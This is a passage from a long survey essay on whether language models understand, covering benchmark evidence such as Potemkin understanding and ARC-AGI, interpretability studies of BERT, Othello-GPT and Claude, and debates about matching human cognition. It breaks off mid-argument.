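Another of Apple's results is harder to rebut. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Apple's team suspected that river crossings with more than two pairs are rare in the training text. If familiarity matters more than length, the model was relying at least partly on solutions it had seen.

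### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Teachers assume that a pupil who can define a concept and answer a few questions about it has understood it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues asked in 2025 when that assumption carries over to language models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that expose them. Call the set of human misunderstandings F<sub>h</sub> and the set of a model's possible misunderstandings F<sub>m</sub>. An exam on which everyone in F<sub>h</sub> gets something wrong is a valid test for people. It is sure to be valid for the model only if

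F<sub>m</sub> ⊆ F<sub>h</sub>

A model might answer every question about a concept correctly and still have the concept wrong in a way that no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues called this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. They then had to recognise examples, produce their own, and edit a text so that it became or stopped being an example. On a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means guessing, models that had given a correct definition averaged 0.55 at recognising examples and 0.40 at each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for example, explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third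 lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

The argument about exams is sound, and it applies to every human exam that developers cite as evidence of a model's ability. But people also state rules correctly and then misapply them. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who could explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. Many who got it right still thought it "less even" than 400. Mancoridis and colleagues had no comparable figures for people on their own tasks, so it is unclear how much worse the models did than people would have.

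A model might also argue well without being able to judge an argument. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 of them between a person and a model. Of the people who debated a version of GPT-4 Turbo equipped with formal rules of debate, 11 per cent said they had changed their minds. Five professional annotators and four language models then marked the transcripts on questions such as whether the reasons supported the thesis. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.86 with one another on the arguments. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question.

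The models were also inconsistent. In 55 per cent of cases on average, they chose as winner the player whose arguments they had given the most points, compared with 73 per cent for people. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a system can keep up a convincing debate without being able to show that it knows what the debate is about. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because no single system was shown to argue well and judge badly. They deliberately used judging models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, that had not taken part in the debates. The annotators also agreed rather poorly on who had won, with a kappa of 0.41.

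Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on the results of psychological experiments, is a cleaner case. According to SciTechDaily, its creators announced in Nature in July 2025 that it could reproduce human responses in 160 tasks, and many people saw it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the description of a task with the words "Please choose option A". Anyone who understood the instruction would choose A every time, but Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original experiment.

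Centaur must have been using something other than the description, such as regularities in the order of earlier choices. That is a serious problem for a model of human cognition, because people do as they are told in such experiments. The result is weak evidence about language models in general, since ordinary chatbots follow this instruction easily. Centaur's extra training may have taught it to ignore instructions, because it could predict the choices in the data without them.

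### Puzzles designed to defeat memory

In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills instead of how many it already has. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made from small grids of coloured squares. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules involve symmetry, counting, objects that move until they hit something, and similar ideas. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep many of the puzzles secret.

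| Version | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-4o, about 5% | o3, 76% to 88%, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3, about 3% | GPT-5.2 Pro, 54%, December 2025; Gemini 3 Deep Think, 85%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Best models at launch, below 1% | |

On the second version, the average person scored about 60 per cent, and at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. Models' scores therefore rose from almost nothing to well above the average person's in under a year, on puzzles the models had not seen. This is among the best behavioural evidence that they can do more than repeat their training text.

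The puzzles were new but of a familiar type. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, noticed that Gemini 3's reasoning referred to the colours correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not explain which colour each one stood for. The model's training data must have included the format. Such practice is legitimate, and people also get better at new crosswords by doing a lot of them. But Chollet wanted to measure skill with little practice, and a high score after much practice is weaker evidence of that.

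ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so players must work out the controls and the goal by experiment. A model's score for a level is the number of actions a good human player needed divided by the number the model took, squared. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore scores 1 per cent. The low scores at launch reflect levels that models finished inefficiently as well as levels they failed, and developers have since replaced those models several times.

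### Mistakes that people share

Some critics conclude from a model's failure on a reworded problem that it does not really reason. They usually assume that people would not fail in the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan tested this assumption by giving 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios, each with a gap to fill from two options. In one, a painting is north of Ali, who then turns around. The painting is still north of Ali, because turning affects only what is in front and behind. People answered 58 per cent of such questions about nearby things correctly, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They answered 64 per cent correctly when the questions were about cities and other distant things, although the reasoning required is the same.

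Overall, people were right 71 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose pattern of successes was most like theirs, scored 61 per cent. Across the types of question, its results and people's had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent, but both were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people make.

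Inattention does not seem to explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested 70 more people and later repeated the questions those people had got wrong. People who had given a wrong answer were much more likely than others to give it again, and some defended it. Small changes in content could greatly affect the answers. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee gets colder, but fewer than 1 per cent said this of stew.

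Confused people would score nearer 50 per cent, so confusion can't explain a score below 1 per cent. People probably assumed that nobody would mention the stove unless the stew was on it or about to be. If so, they understood the scenario sensibly, and the marking scheme was too literal. This weakens the case for calling their answers errors of reasoning, but the comparison with models is no weaker, because models gave similar answers to many of the same questions and critics usually mark models just as literally.

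Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that everyday reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on matching patterns, and that the particular content plays a part throughout. They also found components inside the models that respond to abstract relations, such as "north of", but switching these off reduced the models' resemblance to people less than switching off the components that respond to content. Their conclusion applies best to the models that resemble people. They suspect that the strongest models are also matching patterns, only better, but they could not inspect those models to check.

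### Right once and right every time

By late 2026 the best models found the altered school problems easy, and researchers were looking for simple tasks that models still failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answers them repeatedly. The five best of 18 models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts, but were consistently right across repeats and variants for an average of 86 per cent of families. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) names GPT-6.2 Astra as the best, with 92.4 per cent. The worst model scored 18.6 per cent.

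Much of the drop in the top scores comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, gets four in a row right only 0.97<sup>4</sup> ≈ 89 per cent of the time. The important finding is that models make any errors on questions this easy. But the number of errors can't be used to estimate how often models fail in daily use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong at least once in four attempts. Even if most people can answer a question, they may not answer it and all its variants correctly every time.

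Visual perception accounts for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and letting them reason for longer helps much less there than with text. Models also struggled on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger test of perception. On 16 per cent of its 2,876 questions, all eight of the models first tested failed in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first outright in 11 of 21 abilities but did worse than Qwen 3.8 Max at perceiving colour. A model that miscounts mugs may therefore understand counting but fail to see the mugs correctly. But Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* notes that leading models improved significantly on the exam within six months, so a list of their weaknesses goes out of date quickly.

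### Results that would count against each side

Studdiford and Lupyan argue that uneven performance alone doesn't show that a system understands nothing, because otherwise the people who took 798 for an odd number would not understand numbers. This argument works against anyone who treats a single failure on a reworded problem as decisive, but it doesn't show that models and people fail for the same reasons. Studdiford and Lupyan say that people who get the painting wrong can usually stop, think and see their mistake. No one has shown that models which make the same mistake can do this as reliably. Models also make some mistakes that few people would, such as Centaur's with option A.

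A system that understands some things well and others badly would have an uneven record, and so would one that has memorised some things and not others. The two explanations predict different failures. If a model relies on memory, it should do worse as problems become less like its training text, even when their length and complexity stay the same. If it has grasped the subject, it should do worse as problems get longer or more complicated, and their rarity should matter little.

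By this standard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure on the short river crossing and GPT-4's trouble with base nine count against understanding. Later models' success on unseen ARC puzzles counts for it, though practice on similar puzzles weakens that evidence. A sceptic who says that models only match patterns should therefore name in advance a new kind of problem that people can solve but pattern matching supposedly cannot. If models solve it the first time they encounter it, and still solve it when the details change, the sceptic has lost that argument. Calling the success a more sophisticated kind of matching would make the sceptic's claim impossible to test.

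People who believe that models understand take a similar risk. They often blame a failure on the prompt, the output limit or a blurred picture, and they are sometimes right, as with the Tower of Hanoi. But suppose people and a model do equally well on the original problems, and both then get altered versions with clear instructions and plenty of room to work. If the people keep succeeding while the model fails in repeated trials, the model's original success came from something other than understanding those problems.

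## What researchers have found inside the models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can study a model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Anyone who has the model's weights can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them, and rerun the rest of the calculation. Nobody can do this with a person's brain. The numbers are hard to interpret, though, because a large model performs billions of operations for each token and none of the numbers is labelled with what it represents.

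### The number of a subject

In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", the verb has to be "is" because "author" is singular, although the plural "teachers" is nearer. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for the number of the subject, singular or plural, inside BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. At each layer, BERT has a list of 768 numbers for each word. The method works like this:

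1. Run BERT on sentences with singular and plural subjects, and save the list of numbers, h, for each subject.
2. Train a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the total is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.
3. Check the probe on new sentences. If it still sorts them correctly, h carries information about number.
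4. Change h so that the probe gives the opposite answer, leaving the rest of h as it was.
5. Let BERT continue from the changed h, and see whether it now prefers "are".

For the fourth step, think of the probe's weights as a direction, u, scaled to length 1. The probe's total, λ, measures how far h extends in that direction. The researchers replace h with

h − αλu

If α is 1, the new total is zero and the information about number is gone. If α is 2, the total changes sign. For example, if h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and u is (0.6, 0.8), the total is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With α = 2, h becomes (2, 1) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.4, −2.2), and the new total is −2.

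Hao and Linzen got the largest effect with eight such directions and α = 5. When they changed BERT's eighth layer, the share of verb forms it got right fell from 91.7 to 15.4 per cent. If the change had only destroyed information, BERT would have been right about half the time. They made the same change to words that have no number, such as "that", and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Changing eight random directions made its predictions of those words far worse. The directions Hao and Linzen used therefore seem to encode number and little else.

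Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that BERT uses separate codes for the number of nouns and of verbs. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied six larger models, with between 124 million and 32 billion weights, and found that a single direction controls subject-verb agreement in each. Given "The key next to the cabinets", one model assigned a probability of 0.51 to "is" and 0.06 to "are". After Schiffman flipped the direction, the probabilities were 0.01 and 0.75. When Schiffman altered the direction throughout a longer text, GPT-2 Medium continued the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal".

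### Information, use and error

Philosophers usually ask for more than a correlation before they call something a representation. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but nothing in the tree uses that information. According to Millière and Buckner, most theories agree that an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents, and that the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. Researchers test for the information with probes and for its use with interventions.

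Many philosophers add a third requirement, that the state can be wrong. If a bee triggers the state a frog uses to detect flies, that state is wrong, because natural selection preserved it for catching flies. Training may give a network's states functions in a similar way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that a state's function depends partly on the later parts of the system that use it.

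*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes a way to look for errors in a model's internal state. Researchers find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly chooses a plural verb, then check whether a probe of the model's internal state also indicates "plural". If it does, they shift the state towards "singular". If the model then chooses the right verb, its original error probably arose because the state misrepresented the subject. In an early experiment on a recurrent network, this correction improved the network's accuracy. The test can't replace a theory of what the state is supposed to track, because calling the state wrong already assumes that it represents grammatical number.

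Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third demand because, it argues, neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. A driver with a correct map still won't arrive if the steering fails. The disagreement hardly matters for grammatical number, because training penalises wrong verbs and so gives the state a clear function. It matters more for states that are supposed to represent cities or people.

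### A board that the network never saw

The best-known evidence for a world model, an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged, comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show each disc's current colour.

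Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules or any sign that there was a board, so "E3" was just one of 60 arbitrary tokens. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. The network could not have memorised the answers, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

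They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Simple probes like the one for BERT were wrong on more than 20 per cent of squares, while probes that were small two-layer networks were wrong on 1.7 per cent. When Li and colleagues applied the two-layer kind to an untrained network, it was wrong on at least 25 per cent of squares, so most of the information must have come from what Othello-GPT had learned rather than from the probe's own computation.

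To test whether the network used the information the probe detected, the researchers altered the network's internal activity until the probe indicated a different colour for one disc. Across 1,000 tests, the network's new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors. The intervention worked equally well with positions that no legal game can reach, which shows that the network was not just recalling a similar game.

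Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the simple probes had failed. The network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right for up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Nanda and colleagues could then change a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single list of numbers to the network's internal activity at each layer, and this changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reported that seven other models, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, can also learn the layout of the board from lists of moves.

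Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut is often enough to find them. Later researchers found that the network updates the board with a large collection of local rules, such as one that changes a single square only when someone plays A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. The network stores and uses the board position, but it doesn't seem to have the single general rule for trapping discs that a person would use to explain the game.

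### Maps of place and time

An Othello board is much simpler than the world people write about. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the earth from Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and trained simple probes to predict latitude and longitude. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the largest model's probe scored 0.91 on places it had not been trained on. Probes for the year in which historical figures died scored 0.84. For locations within New York City the score was only 0.36, probably because many of the places were obscure.

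Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the geography in their map might come from the probe rather than the model. If the model encoded only which country each place is in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates during training and put every French town in the middle of France. To check this, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They measured the error for a place as the share of places whose predicted points were nearer to its true position than its own predicted point was. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in a country left out of training. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right spot. This is fairly good evidence that the model itself encodes some geography, though Gurnee and Tegmark call it weak because groupings that cross national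 borders might produce the same result.

The probes show only that the information is present in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that respond to place or date and ran some basic interventions on them, but these were less thorough than the tests on Othello-GPT.

### Following one answer through Claude

A probe finds only what the researcher has thought to look for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a more open-ended method on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron usually helps represent many unrelated things, so they trained a second network to reproduce the model's internal calculations using *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They could then trace which features contributed to which others, and to the answer, for a given prompt. They checked the result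 by changing features in the original model.

When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using an association and a two-step inference at once. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes a similar experiment with the prompt "the opposite of small is". Replacing the internal values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" changed the answer from "large" to "little". Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

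Lindsey and colleagues also had Claude complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of that line, before Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green", although this no longer rhymed. Claude was trained to predict one token at a time, but here it chose a word several tokens ahead and built the line around it.

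To add 36 and 59, Claude used parallel routes. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. But when asked how it got this, Claude described the method taught in schools, of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to do addition separately during training. People also misdescribe how they reach their answers, but the example is a good reason not to accept a model's account of its own reasoning without looking inside the model.

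Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. The published cases show that Claude can plan a rhyme or take an unspoken intermediate step, but not how often it does so.

### Rules of thumb, impossible streets and planets without gravity

Other researchers have found less order inside models. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models do simple arithmetic. They traced most of the computation to a small share of the neurons, each of which followed a crude rule. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron might respond because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every answer in that range. Others respond to the last digit or to a range of inputs. No single rule is enough to produce the correct answer, but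 more of the rules raise its probability than that of any other answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics", and concluded that the models had neither memorised the sums nor learned a general algorithm.

Claude appears to add 36 and 59 in much the same way, using a collection of rules about ranges. Whether this counts as adding depends on how wide a range of numbers the method works for. Levesque's pamphlet for adding numbers, with its table of single digits, works for numbers of any length. A collection of rules about ranges works only where the model has learned enough of them in training, so it can be accurate on ordinary sums and fail on long ones.

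Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always proposed a legal next turn, and could produce valid routes between places that were never paired in its training data. A probe could also recover the current junction from its internal activations quite well. But the model's answers did not fit a single map. It often allowed different continuations after two routes that ended at the same junction, even when the taxi had the same destination. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed other roads.

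The faulty map made the model bad at handling detours. When Vafa and colleagues forced it to make an unplanned turn about 1 per cent of the time, it completed about two thirds of journeys correctly, down from nearly all. A model trained on random routes coped much better than one trained on the shortest routes, probably because it had seen what happens after a wrong turn. On the same tests, an Othello model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did poorly. A network may therefore form a coherent model of its world from varied examples but not from expert choices alone.

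In 2025 Vafa and another team trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether it had found the law behind the orbits, Newton's law of gravitation:

F = Gm<sub>1</sub>m<sub>2</sub>/r<sup>2</sup>

The researchers trained the network a little further, on a small number of examples, to predict the force on each planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should have learned this easily, but this network's predictions were poor. The researchers searched for a formula that fitted the predictions and found a meaningless one, which changed when they used a different set of solar systems.

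This doesn't show that the network had memorised orbits. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately in the early seventeenth century without knowing the law of gravitation, and hardly anyone would say he understood nothing about them. But Newton's law also applies to falling apples and spacecraft. If understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, the network understood planets narrowly at best, and its excellent predictions didn't reveal this.

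### Degrees of understanding

These results don't fit well with a simple yes or no. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to see how it hangs together. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, and tie each to something that researchers can look for inside a model:

| Kind of understanding | What the model needs | Example |
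|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, and that can change as the facts do | The board in Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases | Addition on a circle |

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude that responds to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to photographs of it, but hardly at all to other bridges. When they fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

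The example of a principle comes from a small transformer that Neel Nanda and another team trained to add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 126 gives 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on all others. After some 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to almost 100 per cent. When the researchers analysed the weights, they found that it was treating each number as an angle on a circle with 113 steps. It combined the two angles with the standard formula

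cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and gave each possible answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score is largest when c is the right answer. On a circle that the numbers go round once (k = 1), the neighbouring answer scores 0.998 instead of 1, which is too close to tell them apart reliably. With k = 40 it scores −0.61, but some answers further away then score nearly 1. The network added up the scores from five circles with different values of k, and only the right answer scored well on all of them. When this mechanism was removed, the network could no longer solve new sums. Beckmann and Queloz count this as a grasp of a principle because the network had stopped depending on remembered cases and started using a rule that covers them all.

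They don't conclude that language models understand as people do. Nothing requires a model's methods to be few or tidy, so it ends up with what they call a "motley mix" of memorised text, shortcuts and general procedures that work at the same time. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly identified whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whatever the subject. But other parts of the model could override it, so the model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruit.

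People make this mistake too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that we can notice a shortcut, override it, and look for a simpler principle. This seems right about people at their best. The mixture also means that finding a good mechanism inside a model doesn't guarantee that it will determine the next answer. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues partly separated the mixture by removing weights that mattered only for a few particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and recalling facts but kept most of its ability to reason logically, so its reasoning can't have consisted mainly of recitation.

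Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles learned during training from principles worked out on the spot. They took models' difficulty with the ARC puzzles as a sign that models were weak at working out principles on the spot. Models have since scored well above the average person on ARC-AGI-2, but nobody has traced how they solve the puzzles, so the scores are behavioural evidence only.

### More symbols, and small models

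Someone who agrees with Searle can accept all these findings, since the man in the Chinese room could do the Dallas calculation by hand and never learn that Texas is a place. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* similarly holds that a system fully represents something only if its operations depend on what its states are about, and not merely on the statistical or syntactic relations between them. Swapping Texas for California can't show which of these the model's operations depend on, because the relations between the words "California", "capital" and "Sacramento" would produce the same answer.

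The findings do count against the claim that a language model contains only statistics about which words follow which, but Searle's argument never depended on that claim. A functionalist would treat the findings as direct evidence about whether a model understands, while Searle would treat them as a more detailed description of the rulebook. Othello is a special case because a disc's being "mine" is little more than its role in the rules, and Othello-GPT's internal state has much of that role. For a feature that represents Texas, it still matters whether anything connects the feature to the place.

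A sceptic may also doubt that small networks tell us much about large ones. Othello has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and involves no chance or hidden information. The networks that learned it learned nothing else. Beckmann and Queloz themselves compare Othello-GPT to a fruit fly in a laboratory. The studies of Llama-2 and Claude partly answer this objection, as do Schiffman's results. All six models Schiffman examined also complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In each, Schiffman found two small groups of directions, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence. Reversing either group made the model rate the other name as more likely.

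But the largest of these six models dates from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the smallest model in its range. The strongest models of late 2026 solve problems that none of these could, and their developers keep the weights private, so outsiders can't check whether they use the same mechanisms. The sceptic's evidence has a similar limitation. The taxi and orbit models were small networks, each trained on one kind of data that didn't include street atlases or physics textbooks. Anyone who discounts Othello-GPT because it is small and specialised has the same reason to discount the taxi model's impossible map of Manhattan as evidence of what chatbots lack.

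## Whether such systems will match human cognition, 2018 to December 2026

In September 2024 six researchers published what they described as a proof that nobody can feasibly create human-like cognition by training a machine on data about people. In February 2026 four others claimed in Nature that human-level intelligence already existed. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by matching a human.

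### What would count as a match

A system might match people by producing equally good *output on set tasks*. Anyone who uses this standard has to specify the tasks and the people, since a model can score higher than the average examination candidate but lower than the best one.

It might also match their *breadth and speed of learning*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave a mathematical definition of this kind in 2007. They defined the intelligence of an agent π as

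Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Each μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game. V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum includes every computable environment but gives simpler ones more weight. The agent has to work out how each environment behaves, so it collects less reward if it learns slowly. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Human abilities aren't part of the definition, so a system could equal a person's score with very different strengths.

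A system might instead match people by *thinking in the same way*, which would include making the same mistakes. Cognitive scientists want this from a model of the mind, though few other users do. A chess program that never blunders is a poor model of a human player because it doesn't make the mistakes people make, even though it plays better than any of them.

### Causes and symbols

In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (January 2018), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that a gap between deep learning and human cognition would last. He thought that deep learning finds correlations but has no natural way to represent causes or to define symbols and combine them freely. For example, people who are told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 know at once whether they have any. Marcus thought that networks could not learn from such a definition and needed thousands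 of examples or more. He recommended combining them with symbolic programs.

Language models now use a new word correctly after a single definition, so this version of the objection has failed. Marcus has since argued that the best systems prove him right, because they write and run symbolic programs. He is partly right, but the systems learned to write those programs from examples. If systems that combine learning with symbolic programs can match people, then Marcus was right about the design, and there is no lasting gap between machine and human cognition.

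Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, made the other half of the argument more exact. A low barometer reading makes a storm more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't. In Pearl's notation,

P(storm | low) > P(storm), but P(storm | do(low)) = P(storm)

Records of barometers and storms cannot establish the second statement by themselves, because it is about an intervention. But text also contains people's accounts of what happened when they intervened, and why, and Pearl acknowledged in 2023 that this gives language models a way around the limit. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that Pearl's objection is really about learning, since a large enough network could certainly contain a causal model. Experiments are needed to show whether training produces one. Training did not produce one in the network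 that predicted planets' orbits without finding the law of gravitation.

### Learning by acting in the world

LeCun believes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In 2022 he proposed that machines should learn, largely from video, to predict what will happen, and use the predictions to plan. In an interview that January, he said that if you push a table, whatever is on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, and that a model trained on text would never learn it, even "GPT-5000". About a year later, language models could correctly answer what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed.

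He has also calculated how much more a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves have 2 million fibres that each carry 10 bytes a second, the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 10<sup>15</sup> bytes

In 2024, LeCun estimated that a sighted child receives visual data amounting to about 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. But children born blind receive none of it and still learn to talk and reason, so neither ability can require that much visual data.

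Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen and adjusts when its expectations prove wrong. Sutton thought that language models could not learn from their mistakes in this way because they had no goal in the outside world. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

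Patel replied that imitation can be the starting point for learning from experience. Training on programs and proofs that a computer can check already gives models a goal and a source of correction. Training them this way to run a business is much harder, because results come late and attempts can't be repeated thousands of times. Sutton also objected that the models stopped learning once their training ended, except for what they could keep in the text they were working on.

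### How much practice a system needs

Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks skill acquired through enormous practice is weak evidence of intelligence. His textbook Deep Learning with Python gives the example of an image classifier that mistakes a leopard-print sofa for a leopard because its training data contained no sofas. He argues that language models likewise fit past data and adapt poorly to anything new.

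Language models get far more practice than people do. A child may encounter about 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much. Chen and his co-authors, who made the announcement in Nature, answer that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year, according to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* That is true of how well they play chess, but Chollet would ask which of them would learn the next game faster.

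A better reply is that a model can learn quickly after its long initial training. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text online. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues repeated the exercise with other models and found that nearly all the benefit came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. Models can therefore learn a new skill from little data, but perhaps in a different way from a linguist.

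### The claim to have proved it impossible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further than these critics. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so that a program for it exists. But they claim to prove that finding one by learning from human behaviour is *intractable*, which means that the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that nobody could ever supply them.

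They imagine an engineer with perfect data and every learning method that anyone will ever invent. The data are pairs of a situation s and what a person did in it, drawn from a distribution D. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, with

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might show in situation s. The fraction is therefore the score for choosing at random, and the program only has to beat it by a small margin, ε. The engineer doesn't even have to succeed every time. The proof that this is still intractable works by contradiction:

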